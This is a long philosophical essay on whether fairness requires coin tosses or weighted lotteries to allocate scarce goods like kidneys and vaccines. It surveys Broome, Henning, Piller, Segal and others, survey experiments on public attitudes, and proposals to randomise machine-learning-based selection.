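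Public institutions may also have to prove to outsiders that they are impartial, and Henning considers whether this requires a lottery. If the worry is sexism, a hospital could draw up one list that alternates between women and men and another in the opposite order, then choose between them with a single coin toss. Every future patient would have an even chance, and the numbers of men and women saved would stay balanced, which separate tosses don't guarantee.

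But then the coin hardly seems necessary, since a sexist gains nothing by choosing one list over the other. A quota requiring equal numbers of men and women would do as well, and officials could pick freely within it. The quota matches the coin only because he stipulates that sex is the only possible bias. Unlike a coin toss, a quota wouldn't stop a doctor from giving this kidney to a friend, Ada, and the next one to a man the doctor has never met.

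### What to tell the loser

The political philosopher Kai Spiekermann starts with Ben after he has lost. Ben can ask why he should accept the result, and the hospital ought to have a good answer. The best answer is that the odds were fair and he could easily have won. Spiekermann compares four methods that give the claimants equal probabilities but differ in whether the hospital can truthfully say this.

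| Method | Who gets the kidney | Could the loser easily have won? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Ada on heads, Ben on tails | Yes, a slightly different throw would have been enough |
| Both conception dates | Whichever of them was conceived on an even date, when only one was and nobody knows which | No, someone conceived on another day would have been a different person |
| One conception date | Ada if she was conceived on an even date, otherwise Ben | Ben could, but Ada could not |
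| Old university lottery | Whoever drew the lower number in a lottery for university places 25 years ago | Only by having led a different life |

The conception methods fail because a different date would almost certainly have meant a different sperm, and so a child with different genes. Using only Ada's date also treats the two patients unequally, since the hospital could give Ben a good answer but not Ada. In the university case, Ben would still have been the same person with a lower number. But he might have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different man, so telling him that he could easily have won isn't much of an answer.

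Spiekermann gives two reasons why this matters. A hospital that tells Ben he would have won if he had been someone else fails to respect him as the person he is. It has also let him hope for something that was never possible, and he will be disillusioned when he finds out.

The account clearly favours the toss over the patient-number rule, but less clearly over a doctor's whim. If the whim might easily have gone the other way, Ben could easily have won. Spiekermann can rule out the whim because he also requires fair probabilities, but he doesn't derive that requirement from what we owe to losers. He assumes that an impartial hospital already prefers a lottery to handing over the kidney directly. His theory is therefore better at ranking lotteries than at explaining why the hospital should hold one.

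### Whether anybody owes Ben a toss

The last defence Henning considers appeals to agreement. If two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser has no complaint, because the agreement has changed who is entitled to the car. Patients in an emergency can rarely agree to anything, so a defender of lotteries has to say that they ought to agree. But the obvious reasons why they ought to are reasons of fairness, and whether fairness requires a toss is the question the defence was meant to answer.

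Ben might also have a selfish reason to agree if he suspects that the doctors favour Ada and wants to secure even odds. But if it is wrong to save anyone without a toss, as defenders of lotteries believe, Ben would be agreeing only to avoid being wronged, and consent of that kind doesn't justify much.

Henning admits that he shares the feeling that Ben has a complaint if nobody tosses a coin, but he doesn't trust it. The feeling seems limited. If the captain of a lifeboat has no coin or straws and just picks someone to save, few of us would call this immoral, and nobody would blame the captain for leaving the coin at home. He also thinks it is easy to explain why we have the feeling even if it is mistaken. Talk of distributing chances makes them sound like goods. We may confuse equal chances with equal opportunities, which most people support. And we would like to believe that something can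 make a tragic choice less tragic.

Unlike the can openers, this part of the case threatens Broome's theory, which starts from the common judgement that a toss is fair. Henning also asks for an explanation of why we owe people equal chances, and says that asserting they have a claim to them doesn't provide one. Broome's appeal to equal treatment won't satisfy a sceptic who doubts that chances are the relevant kind of treatment.

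The lifeboat case is less of a problem, because some duties depend on having the means to fulfil them. A person with a phone has to call an ambulance, even though a person without one does nothing wrong by not calling. Broome also weighs fairness against other things, so he can agree that the captain shouldn't waste time looking for a coin.

Henning objects only to blaming people who don't hold lotteries, not to lotteries themselves. If he is right, Harsanyi may have been justified in seeing no difference between the toss and giving the kidney to Ada, and critics of utilitarianism will need other objections to it.

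### Weighted coins, secret tosses and fixed rules

On all of these accounts, a fair toss is a good way to decide between Ada and Ben. They differ on what to do when something about the draw is unusual. The table shows whether the hospital may act on the result under each account, assuming that nobody has tried to influence it.

| Account | Weighted coin that everybody thought was fair | Fair coin tossed in secret beforehand | Long-standing rule that the lower patient number wins |
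|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the chance | No | Yes | No |
| Broome's equal treatment | No | Probably | No |
| Keeping bad reasons out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good answer for the loser | No | Yes, if the toss was recent | No |
| No lottery owed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Henning uses the weighted coin against the view that lotteries serve only to keep bad reasons out. Everyone believes the coin is fair, and Ada wins. Just before the operation, scientists discover that the coin was heavily biased in her favour. No bad reason affected the choice, so on that view the hospital has no cause to reconsider. But many people who favour lotteries will think Ben has a complaint. Broome agrees, because he thinks a candidate can complain if winning was "never on the cards".

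Saunders agrees with the shares view that a chance is a substitute for the good, but he thinks that a draw is fair as long as nobody has reason to believe that either result is more likely. A biased coin will do if the person who calls doesn't know which way it is biased. Henning replies that merely not knowing your prospects can't be a substitute for a kidney. This seems right, since chances must be more than ignorance if they are supposed to be shares of a good.

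Wasserman takes up Elster's question of whether the badly mixed US draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 were unfair. Apparently nobody was suspected of intending the poor mixing, knowing about it, or expecting it to favour any particular group. Wasserman holds that a lottery needs only to be even relative to what people know, and by that standard poor mixing alone doesn't make a draft unfair.

A hospital that worries beforehand that its coin may be biased can toss it twice. It gives the kidney to Ada if the coin lands heads then tails, to Ben if it lands tails then heads, and starts again if both tosses match. Ada and Ben then have equal chances, because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely with any coin whose bias stays the same.

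A secret toss raises the question of when the chance has to occur. Saunders thinks it makes no difference if the coin is tossed and covered before anyone calls, and Elster held that one random event anywhere in the process is enough. Spiekermann would accept a coin that landed a minute ago, but not a result from 25 years ago if something better is available.

The philosopher Johann Frick sees no reason to prefer a ticket for a future draw to a scratch card with the same odds, although whether the card wins is already settled. Spiekermann answers that the loser could easily have bought another card. He contrasts this with a vaccine that will kill 1,000 children out of a million because of their genes, when there is no time to find out which ones. As far as anyone can tell, each child has the same risk, but those 1,000 could never have survived the vaccine.

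Whether a fixed rule is acceptable depends on who knows what. If the hospital adopted the patient-number rule long before Ada and Ben arrived, nobody could have designed it to help Ada. If a doctor who can see both numbers proposes the rule today, the doctor may well be favouring her, and a defender of the sanitizing effect should object. Saunders also warns about rules that seem even only when we ignore who the claimants are. Suppose a white child and a black child have equal claims to one school place, and the school always admits the white child. Somebody with an equal chance of being either child would face even odds and could not complain. But the actual children already know who they are, and the black child has no chance. The example matters for algorithms that break ties by an arbitrary rule.

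### What people think of coin tosses

Broome appeals to a common judgement, so it matters how many people share it. It has plenty of support among academics. Thomas et al. (2025), in *Lottery or triage*, note that many have endorsed random selection for scarce medical treatments. The public is less enthusiastic. Saunders wrote his article after an outcry in England over Brighton and Hove council's decision to allocate school places by lottery.

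*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the main scenario, a hospital has one intensive care place for two patients, a woman of 69 and a man of 32. The man caused the crash that injured them both, but he would probably live longer. Some participants judged whether the reasons for saving each patient were equally strong. Others chose whether the hospital should save the woman, save the man or toss a coin.

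| Scenario | Participants | Judged the reasons equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash victims, most appropriate action | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Crash victims, fairest action | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney, two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, many more people judged the reasons equal than would toss a coin. For the article and the evening out, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The crash victims differ in ways that might matter, so their case isn't quite the same as Ada and Ben's. Another experiment, with 144 students, included a closer case, in which the two people were middle-aged women with no relevant difference between them. Students who saw this case first rated the coin only 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability and 3.5 for fairness. The ratings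 were 5.5 and 5.3 among students who had just rated the case of the older woman and the young man, perhaps because the contrast showed them how alike the two women were.

Keren and Teigen describe coin tosses as inappropriate but fair, though most people they asked about the coin on its own did not call it fair. When they asked people to compare four random methods, 39% ranked the coin fairest, more than chose any other method.

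The wording also made a large difference. Of the students who could choose to toss a coin between the crash victims, 30% did so, but 67% of another group chose to "use a random device", and 78% of a third chose to give both victims an equal chance. Each group had only about 40 students. The last figure might reflect the confusion with equal opportunity that Henning suspects, but the 67% is harder to explain that way. Many people seem to accept the principle of a random choice but dislike seeing a doctor toss a coin.

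Part of this dislike is unrelated to fairness between people. Keren and Teigen mention an unpublished experiment in which people also objected to a doctor tossing a coin to choose between two treatments for a single cancer patient. They suggest that we expect important decisions to rest on reasons, for which somebody can be held responsible. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin to decide between 20 and 30 days in jail. But in the criminal case that followed an 1841 shipwreck, the judge held that the crew should have drawn lots before throwing people out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Those people had equal rights to stay, and there was no better reason for choosing among them.

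Stone's account gets support from an experiment in which the danger of favouritism made a coin toss more acceptable, though not popular. The 81 participants considered a case with two kidney patients. On average, they rated the toss's acceptability 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and 5.5 when one was a distant relative of the doctor's.

Other studies also find limited support. In a large Swiss survey on where to put nuclear waste, only 26% of respondents accepted a lottery, and Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997) concluded in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions* that lotteries are acceptable only among options that are already efficient. People may be more receptive when a survey asks about probabilities. *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (2025) reports strong support for randomisation among 301 people surveyed between 2020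 and 2022. But the patients differed in age, and 17% of respondents favoured equal probabilities, while 63% gave priority to the younger patient and 20% to the older.

People's judgments of fairness also depend on details that don't affect the odds. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes nine coin-toss studies with small stakes such as snacks or a boring task. In the pooled results, people who lost a toss thought both the procedure and the outcome less fair if they hadn't tossed the coin themselves. When participants first agreed that it didn't matter who tossed, their fairness ratings no longer depended on who did, but those who hadn't tossed the coin were still less pleased with the outcome.

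## When claims are unequal: a weighted lottery or the strongest claim

So far Ada and Ben have been alike in every relevant respect, but two patients hardly ever are. Suppose Ben's kidneys are failing a little more slowly than Ada's, so he needs the transplant slightly less and his claim is slightly weaker. He had a 50% chance of the kidney when their claims were equal, and the hospital now has to decide how much of that chance he keeps.

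Broome thinks Ben should keep nearly all of his chance. In a passage that Piller quotes, Broome imagines two equally needy people who each have a fair 50 percent chance of some food. If one of them becomes very slightly less needy, Broome finds it implausible that this person's fair chance should drop to nothing. His argument relies on continuity, the principle that a small change in people's claims should make only a small change in how we treat them. If the hospital always favors the stronger claim, Ben's chance falls from a half to zero as soon as Ada's need exceeds his by any amount.

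In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) uses the same argument against tossing a fair coin when the difference between two people is trivial and choosing directly when it is serious. If the difference grows gradually, the policy must switch from the toss to the direct choice at some point, where a minute addition decides who lives. He takes from Kamm the example of a runaway trolley that will kill one of two people, depending on the track, and on one track will also destroy flowers that many people enjoy. Kamm thinks the flowers should play no part in the decision, but Segal would let them shift the odds slightly. With ten onlookers who would each lose a thousandth of their well-being, his formula spares the flowers with a probability of 0.504. Broome need not accept this shift in the odds, since nobody owes it to the person standing near the flowers to preserve them, and they don't strengthen that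 person's claim. But the point about switching also applies to differences in need.

Continuity rules out a sudden drop, but it allows many gradual rules. Ben's chance could shrink smoothly and reach zero once his claim was half as strong as Ada's. Broome gets from continuity to a weighted lottery through his general principle that we should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If Ada's claim to some grain is twice as strong as Ben's, she should get two thirds of it. A kidney can't be shared out like grain, so Broome puts chances in the place of shares. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes this as a formula. If the claimants' strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then

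chance of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

In a lottery weighted in proportion to the strength of claims, a claim twice as strong as its only rival has a 2/3 chance of winning, and three claims with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 have chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Broome saw that this is puzzling. If it is fair for Ada to have the better odds, then she has more reason to get the kidney. He asked, "So why not let them have it without a lottery?" He answered that handing it over would override Ben's claim, and an overridden claim gets no satisfaction, however strong it was. He also warned against taking "proportion" too precisely. He insisted only that equal claims get equal satisfaction, that stronger claims get more than weaker ones, and that weaker ones get some. Odds of 60 to 40 for a claim twice as strong would meet these conditions, so the exact formula goes further than Broome did. His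 opponents mostly reject the condition that weaker claims get some satisfaction.

Piller points out that another principle fits the original case of Ada and Ben just as well: treat equal claims equally and, when claims are unequal, satisfy the stronger. He argues against this principle with an example of a divisible good. If two people produce something together and one has contributed more, it seems unfair to give her all of it. That is a good reason to divide grain or money in proportion to people's claims. It does less to settle how to allocate a kidney, because there the question is whether a chance can substitute for a share.

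### A life against a little finger

Hooker asks us to imagine one dose of medicine that would save either your life or his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, proportional odds would give you 999 chances in 1,000 and him one. Hooker cannot see how it could be right to take any risk that he would get the medicine. He writes, "Letting the stronger claim win seems completely fair". Stone agrees that whoever has the stronger claim should get the good, and thinks impartiality demands this. On a view like this, a lottery is appropriate only when claims are exactly equal.

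Hooker accepts proportion in some cases. In his 2005 article, also called *Fairness*, he discusses a man who owes £400 to one person and £800 to another but has only £600. The man should pay them £200 and £400. But we often reward desert on a winner-takes-all basis. The most deserving candidate should get the whole job, and the first company to patent a medicine gets the profits even if a rival developed it a few months later. Hooker thinks whether we should reward desert proportionally presumably depends on what people agreed beforehand.

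The job is an awkward case for Broome, because few people think that a candidate who comes a close second has been cheated of a 49 percent chance. However, an employer wants the best person for reasons unrelated to what it owes the applicants, and usually announces in advance that the best candidate will win. Either fact could explain why we accept the result.

Piller objects that the medicine case is also a poor test of fairness, because a life is a much greater benefit than a finger, so anyone who wants to do the most good will favour saving the life, whatever fairness requires. He proposes a case in which the benefit is the same. Two people finish a task early, and only one of them can go home. If one has done far more of the work, Piller would feel uneasy if a weighted lottery sent the other home, and he thinks this unease is about fairness. If one has done only slightly more, a weighted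 lottery seems to him a good way to decide. He therefore agrees with Hooker about large differences and with Broome about small ones.

Piller thinks Hooker cannot accept the verdict about small differences. If claims are simply reasons, and we should always act on the stronger reason, then how much stronger it is doesn't matter. Someone who did 51 percent of the work should go home just as surely as someone who did 90 percent.

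Wu reaches similar verdicts in two kidney cases. If a transplant would give Mary nineteen more years and Larry one, a weighted lottery gives Larry one chance in twenty, and it seems greatly unfair if he wins. If Carla would gain eleven years and Karl nine, the odds are 11 to 9, and it seems much less troubling if Karl wins. Wu explains the difference by saying that Mary's benefit is so large that it outweighs whatever fairness a lottery would add. This can't explain Piller's case of the two workers, though. An afternoon off is worth the same to both, so the harder worker wouldn't benefit more from it. If it is wrong to risk giving the afternoon to the other worker, the reason must be fairness.

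### Comparing the fairness losses

Piller defends Broome by arguing that a weighted lottery is fair in one way and unfair in another. It gives people chances that match their claims, but it may also give the good to the person with the weaker claim. If the hospital gives the good directly to the person with the stronger claim, it avoids that risk but takes away the weaker claimant's chance. To find the fairer option, we have to compare these two losses in fairness.

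Suppose two people's claims warrant chances of 51 and 49 percent. Choosing the stronger claimant cuts the other person's chance from 49 percent to zero. A lottery carries a 49 percent risk that the weaker claim wins, but that claim is almost as strong, so little goes wrong if it does. Piller reports that Broome thinks removing the chance is the greater unfairness in this case, and that the hospital should hold the lottery.

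If the chances are instead 90 and 10 percent, removing the 10 percent chance is a much smaller loss, and giving the afternoon off to someone who did a tenth of the work would be seriously unfair. Piller therefore judges it fairer to satisfy the stronger claim. He concludes that Broome can agree with Hooker about the medicine, and that a weighted lottery is fairer overall only when claims are similar in strength.

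Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, replies that Piller considers how unfair it would be if the weaker claim won but doesn't properly allow for how unlikely that is. Van Gils argues that the unfairness must be multiplied by its probability, and concludes that the weighted lottery is then always preferable on Broome's theory.

A toy model, which neither of them uses, shows how their views differ. Let the two claims have strengths *a* and *b*, where *a* > *b* and *a* + *b* = 1. Assume that an outcome is unfair to the extent of the claim it leaves unmet, so the unfairness is *b* if the stronger claimant gets the good and *a* if the weaker one does. If the hospital picks the stronger claimant, the unfairness in outcome is certain to be *b*. In a weighted lottery, the stronger claimant wins with probability *a* and the weaker with probability *b*, so the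 expected unfairness is *ab* + *ba* = 2*ab*. The lottery therefore adds 2*ab* − *b* = *b*(*a* − *b*) to the expected unfairness in outcome.

Picking the stronger claimant also takes a chance of *b* away from the weaker one. If a lost unit of chance counts *w* times as much as a unit of unfairness in outcome, this loss comes to *wb*. The lottery is fairer when *b*(*a* − *b*) is less than *wb*, that is, when *a* − *b* is less than *w*.

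| Strengths of the claims | Extra outcome unfairness from the lottery | Chance removed by picking the stronger | Lottery is fairer if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0098 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.000998 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

If *w* is 1 or more, the hospital should always hold the lottery, as van Gils says. If *w* is one half, the lottery is fairer until the claims reach 75 to 25, and beyond that the hospital should pick the stronger claim. Piller gives this sort of answer. If *w* is zero, only the outcome counts, so the hospital should pick the stronger claim however small the difference.

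Van Gils is right that the probabilities matter. Piller suggests that as a claim gets weaker, its winning becomes more unfair, and that this makes up for its lower chance of winning. In the model this is true only until the claims reach 75 to 25, after which the lottery's expected unfairness also falls. Piller's conclusion can still hold, because the chance that the weaker claimant is denied when the stronger claim is simply picked falls even faster. The conclusion then depends on whether a lost chance counts for less than an unfair outcome, and Piller admits that this judgement has to come from outside Broome's theory.

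The model also depends on how we measure the loss of chances. Van Gils considers four measures, one of which also counts what the stronger claimant unfairly gains. Adding that gain doubles the measured unfairness of picking, and the lottery is then always better once *w* reaches one half.

Broome's words support both readings. Van Gils stresses that Broome insisted stronger claims must not simply override weaker ones. Piller stresses that Broome recommended lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal" and called the choice between a lottery and the strongest claim "a complicated judgement".

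Piller's position also brings back a smaller version of the drop that the continuity argument was meant to avoid. With *w* at one half, the weaker claimant has a 26 percent chance when the claims are 74 to 26 and none when they are 76 to 24. Piller could reply that the two options are equally fair at the switching point, so changing from one to the other there wrongs nobody. For someone who thinks that losing a half chance matters, this is a better defence than any available for always satisfying the stronger claim.

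### When outcomes come first

Lazenby holds that a lottery can never make up for a less fair outcome, and ranks fairness of outcomes *lexically* above fairness of chances. On this view, the hospital should consider chances only if options tie for the fairest outcome. If Ada's claim is stronger than Ben's by any margin, she should get the kidney outright.

In practice this comes close to using lotteries as tie-breakers, but the reasons are different. For a utilitarian, a tie means that nothing more is at stake. Lazenby thinks something still is, because having a chance gives a claim a kind of satisfaction, and supports this with cases where people receive chances one after another. If Ada had a chance last month and lost, that is some reason to give Ben the next one. This is hard to explain if a lottery only expresses respect, since Ada would then have received nothing last month that could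 count against her now.

Lazenby also corrects Broome's remark that a lottery will generally give the good to somebody without the strongest claim. In a weighted lottery between two people, the stronger claimant has the better odds. But Broome's remark can be true of larger groups. If one person's claim is twice as strong as each of nine others, that person has two chances in eleven and will lose about four times in five. The risk that worries Hooker therefore grows with the number of claimants, even if each rival's claim is much weaker.

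If a lost chance matters, it is hard to see why it could never outweigh even the slightest gain in the fairness of the outcome. A defender of strict priority could say that trivial differences don't affect the strength of claims, so Carla's three extra days leave her claim equal to Karl's. Piller agrees that not every difference in benefit counts, since a cheerful person has no stronger claim than a gloomy one. But if three extra days don't count and three extra years do, the difference must start to count somewhere in between, and on Lazenby's view Karl would lose his whole chance at that point.

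### Putting numbers on claims

A weighted lottery requires a measure of how much stronger one claim is than another, whereas a rule that favours the stronger claim requires only a ranking. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood think that this makes Broome's view unworkable. As Sharadin recounts the objection, they suppose that one patient will die without a medicine and the other will lose a finger or, in a second version, an arm. That other patient should have better odds when an arm is at stake, but nobody can calculate how much better. Fairness cannot require the impossible, they argue, so it does not require proportional odds.

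Sharadin replies that the formula needs only relative strengths. If two patients will both die without the medicine, we can give them equal odds without knowing how strong either claim is, and if we know that one claim is about twice as strong as another, we can give it about twice the odds. The objection would also count against dividing grain in proportion to claims, which needs the same numbers, yet hardly anybody thinks that fairness permits giving all the grain to the person with the stronger claim.

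Sharadin's main reply separates what fairness requires from what people must know to comply. Some philosophers hold that a rational person must update their degrees of belief by an exact mathematical rule. Few of us know our degrees of belief precisely, but this doesn't show that the rule is wrong. We look for ways to approximate it, and we could do the same with claims.

This answers the objection as a criticism of Broome's principle, but it does less for a hospital that never divides anything. Such a hospital could follow Hooker just by ranking claims, and it would need a further argument for taking on the harder job of measuring their ratios. Imprecise odds may still be better than none, though. If the right odds are 60 to 40 and the hospital uses 55 to 45, each claimant's chance is off by five percentage points, compared with forty if the hospital picks the stronger claimant.

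Piller thinks some cases are easy. If one person worked nine hours on a shared task and another worked one, the odds would obviously be 9 to 1, if a lottery were appropriate at all. The case is harder when one person may lose an arm and another a finger. The utility numbers of standard theory are like temperatures, which let us compare differences but not say that one day is twice as hot as another. Broome has argued that we can also compare how well off different people are. Sceptics can use a range instead. Piller would put the claim of the person who may lose an arm between about 75 and 98 percent, and suggests picking a number in that range at random and running the lottery with it. If every number in the range is equally likely, this is the same as a single lottery at the midpoint, about 86.5 percent.

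Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argue that Broome has ruled out expert authorities and fixed rules, the methods that might supply the numbers. Sharadin grants this but denies that it refutes the theory. Piller argues that Broome did not rule out experts and only mentioned that some are biased.

Wu also questions whether the odds should depend on need at all. For Broome, the strength of a patient's need sets the patient's chance. Wu suspects that a claim to a chance comes instead from the doctor's duty of fair treatment, a duty owed equally to every patient. If so, we need an explanation of why the neediest patient should have the best odds.

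Wu instead understands fairness as comparative desert, meaning how well people fare compared with others, given what each deserves. Beth's complaint that Alex got a shorter sentence for the same crime was of this kind. The view supports Broome's idea that fairness is proportional and comparative, and it fits the case of Piller's two workers well. It fits Ada and Ben's case less well, because being sicker doesn't make Ada more deserving in any ordinary sense. Wu also doesn't explain how to turn comparative desert into odds when only one person can have the good.

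### What proportional odds do to the total

Segal avoids the problem of measurement by assuming an answer. The strength of a person's claim is the benefit that person would get, and the benefits of different people are comparable. Suppose the good is worth *u* to one person and *v* to another, and the first gets it with probability *p*. Proportional odds mean that *p* is to 1 − *p* as *u* is to *v*, so *p* = *u*/(*u* + *v*). Segal asks what society would have to be maximising for these to be the best odds, and finds that it is the sum of the square roots of people's expected benefits:

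W = √(*pu*) + √((1 − *p*)*v*).

A small increase in *p* raises the first term at the rate ½√(*u*/*p*) and lowers the second at the rate ½√(*v*/(1 − *p*)). W is highest where the two rates are equal, which is where *p*/(1 − *p*) = *u*/*v*. Segal also proves that only W, and measures of social welfare that rank every option the same way as W, give this result in general. If the good is worth 30 to one person and 15 to the other, the main options compare as follows.

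| Rule | Expected benefits | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the person who benefits more | 30 and 0 | 30 | 5.48 | 0 |
| Lottery with odds of 2 to 1 | 20 and 5 | 25 | 6.71 | 100 |
| Fair toss | 15 and 7.5 | 22.5 | 6.61 | 112.5 |

A utilitarian, who maximises the sum of benefits, would skip the lottery. Maximising the product, an approach economists associate with John Nash, always leads to a fair toss between two people, however unequal their benefits. Of the three, only maximising the sum of the square roots gives odds of 2 to 1. That lottery's expected benefit is 25, compared with 30 for the utilitarian choice, so a person who chooses it gives up a sixth of the expected benefit to give the weaker claimant a chance.

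The formula shows that someone can consistently favour proportional odds, and it measures how much benefit they would give up for them. It isn't a version of Broome's theory, though. Segal notes that Broome disagrees with some of the conclusions, and treating claims as benefits removes the distinction between claims and usefulness that Broome's mission case depends on.

### What the chances should be chances of

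Oddly, with Segal's numbers, the person with twice the claim has twice the probability of getting the good but four times the expected benefit. The same happens with a medicine that has a 1/2 probability of saving one patient and a 1/4 probability of saving another. Segal would give the medicine to the first patient with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, so their probabilities of surviving are 1/3 and 1/12. Segal says half of the advantage comes from the lottery and the other half from nature.

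Someone who cares about survival might want the lottery to offset the advantage nature gives some people instead of adding to it. *The moral importance of selecting people randomly* (Peterson 2008) proposes a lottery for flu vaccine in a pandemic, and criticises several governments for putting too much weight on how much people could contribute to society. *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines* (Saunders 2018) explains that Peterson wants to equalise people's chances of survival, so those in more danger should have a better chance of a dose. The philosopher Hugh McLachlan instead wants citizens to have equal chances of an effective dose, apart from health workers, to whom he thinks the state owes special care.

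Suppose a hospital has one dose of a vaccine that protects completely, and that without it Ada has a 50 percent risk of dying and Ben a 20 percent risk. Equal chances of the dose leave Ada with a 75 percent chance of survival and Ben with 90 percent. To equalise survival, the hospital must give Ada the dose with probability 5/7 and Ben with probability 2/7, and then both have about an 86 percent chance. In this simple case, Broome's weighted lottery would give the same chances of the dose if the strength of a claim were the risk that the vaccine removes, because 5/7 and 2/7 are in the same ratio as 50 and 20.

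They come apart when the treatment works better for some people than for others. In Segal's medicine case, the possible rules give these results.

| Rule | Chances of the medicine | Chances of survival | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the patient it is likelier to help | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Odds in proportion to likely benefit | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/12 | 0.42 |
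| Equal chances of the medicine | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.38 |
| Equal chances of survival | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.33 |

Equalising survival chances reverses Segal's odds and saves the fewest people. Peterson need not equalise them fully. Saunders describes his view as giving extra weight to people whose chances are poor, and the number of lives this justifies giving up depends on the weight. Broome's theory doesn't settle which of these rules is right, because it leaves open whether patients have a claim to treatment or to a long life.

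People may also need different amounts. Saunders supposes that there are 100 ml of vaccine, and that Alpha, who is already ill, needs all of it, while Beta and Gamma need 50 ml each. If we draw lots separately for each 50 ml dose among those still in need, everyone in a draw has the same chance of winning it. But Alpha has to win both draws to survive, which happens one time in nine, while Beta and Gamma each have eleven chances in eighteen. Beta and Gamma are therefore each more than five times as likely to survive as Alpha. The draws can also waste a dose by giving Alpha only one.

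A single coin toss between Alpha and the other two gives each of them a half chance of getting what they need. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* separates the size of a claim from its strength. Alpha has a claim to twice as much vaccine as Beta, but that alone doesn't make Alpha's claim stronger or weaker.

Saunders denies that treating people impartially always means giving them equal chances. Suppose one citizen works in the pharmaceutical industry and, once vaccinated, could help produce more vaccine. Giving her the first dose might improve everybody's chances, including those of people who would otherwise have entered a lottery with her. She has no stronger claim than they do, so Saunders calls the priority unfair, but he still thinks it is good policy.

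## The case for lotteries in place of algorithmic rankings

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose weighted lotteries for organisations that use machine learning to allocate scarce goods such as interviews, organs or training places. Under top-k selection, which picks the k highest-scoring applicants, someone who has the highest score for every job gets every offer, and someone who always falls just below the cutoff gets none. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that fairness often requires organisations to add chance when they select from the scores.

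Advocates of lotteries give two reasons for preferring them to algorithmic rankings. The first, from Broome, is that when more people have a claim to a good than can receive it, a lottery weighted by strength of claim respects the claims of those who lose, while top-k selection overrides them. The second, which does not come from Broome, is that a score is only an estimate, and its errors may repeatedly disadvantage the same people. Even someone who thinks the strongest claim should always win could accept this reason, since nobody knows for certain whose claim is strongest.

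Broome's theory applies to jobs only if applicants have claims to them. Jain and colleagues hold that need, merit and desert can all give people claims, and that some claims exist only once there is something to hand out. The best candidate has no claim to work for a company with no openings, but may have the strongest claim once a job opens up.

### Two conditions and a draw that meets them

Jain and colleagues take two conditions from Broome. People with stronger claims must have higher chances than people with weaker ones, which we can call the *order condition*. Everyone with a claim must also have a chance above zero, which we can call the *some-chance condition*.

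They apply the conditions to selection in rounds. Each person has a claim between 0 and 1, and there are *k* goods. In each round, everyone still without a good has some probability of winning, the probabilities add up to 1, and a draw picks one winner, who then leaves. The selection is fair in their sense if both conditions hold in every round. The simplest rule that meets them is the proportional formula Sharadin gives for Broome's view, recalculated in each round for the people still in the draw.

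Suppose three applicants have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Goods | Rule | Chance for claim of 0.6 | Chance for claim of 0.3 | Chance for claim of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Weighted draw | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One | Top-k selection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | Equal lottery | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two | Weighted draw, round by round | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Two | Top-k selection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
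| Two | Equal lottery | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Top-k selection fails both conditions. When there is one good to allocate, two people with claims get no chance of receiving it, and their chances are equal even though one's claim is three times as strong as the other's. The equal lottery gives everyone a chance but fails the order condition, because the person with the strongest claim has the same chance as the person with the weakest.

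The two conditions determine only the order of the claimants' chances. With one good and three claimants, chances of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 would satisfy both conditions, and so would 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. The second set is very close to an equal lottery, but the first is so close to top-k selection that an organisation already using top-k could adopt it and change almost nothing about whom it selects. Showing that chances should be proportional to the strength of claims requires a further argument.

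The conditions also leave out the part of Broome's theory that has the most support, the requirement that people with equal claims have equal chances. The hospital could therefore hold a draw between Ada and Ben with odds of 9 to 1, and a selection can count as fair on this definition when Broome would call it unfair. The definition is easy to repair, and the proportional formula gives Ada and Ben equal chances.

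In another way the some-chance condition is very demanding, because it protects everyone with any claim at all, whereas Broome's continuity argument protects only people whose claims are almost as strong as the strongest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that Broome finds weighted lotteries plausible when claims are unequal but offers no argument for them. Given the continuity argument, that is a little harsh, but it is fair about very weak claims.

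### Why two goods spoil the proportions

With two goods, the applicant with a claim of 0.6 can win in three ways. This applicant wins the first round with probability 0.6. If the applicant with 0.3 wins it instead, the strongest claimant has 0.6 out of a remaining 0.7 in the next round, and if the applicant with 0.1 wins it, 0.6 out of 0.9. The total is

0.6 + 0.3 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.1 × (0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.92.

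The same calculation gives the others 0.78 and 0.29. A claim twice as strong now brings a chance only about 18 percent higher.

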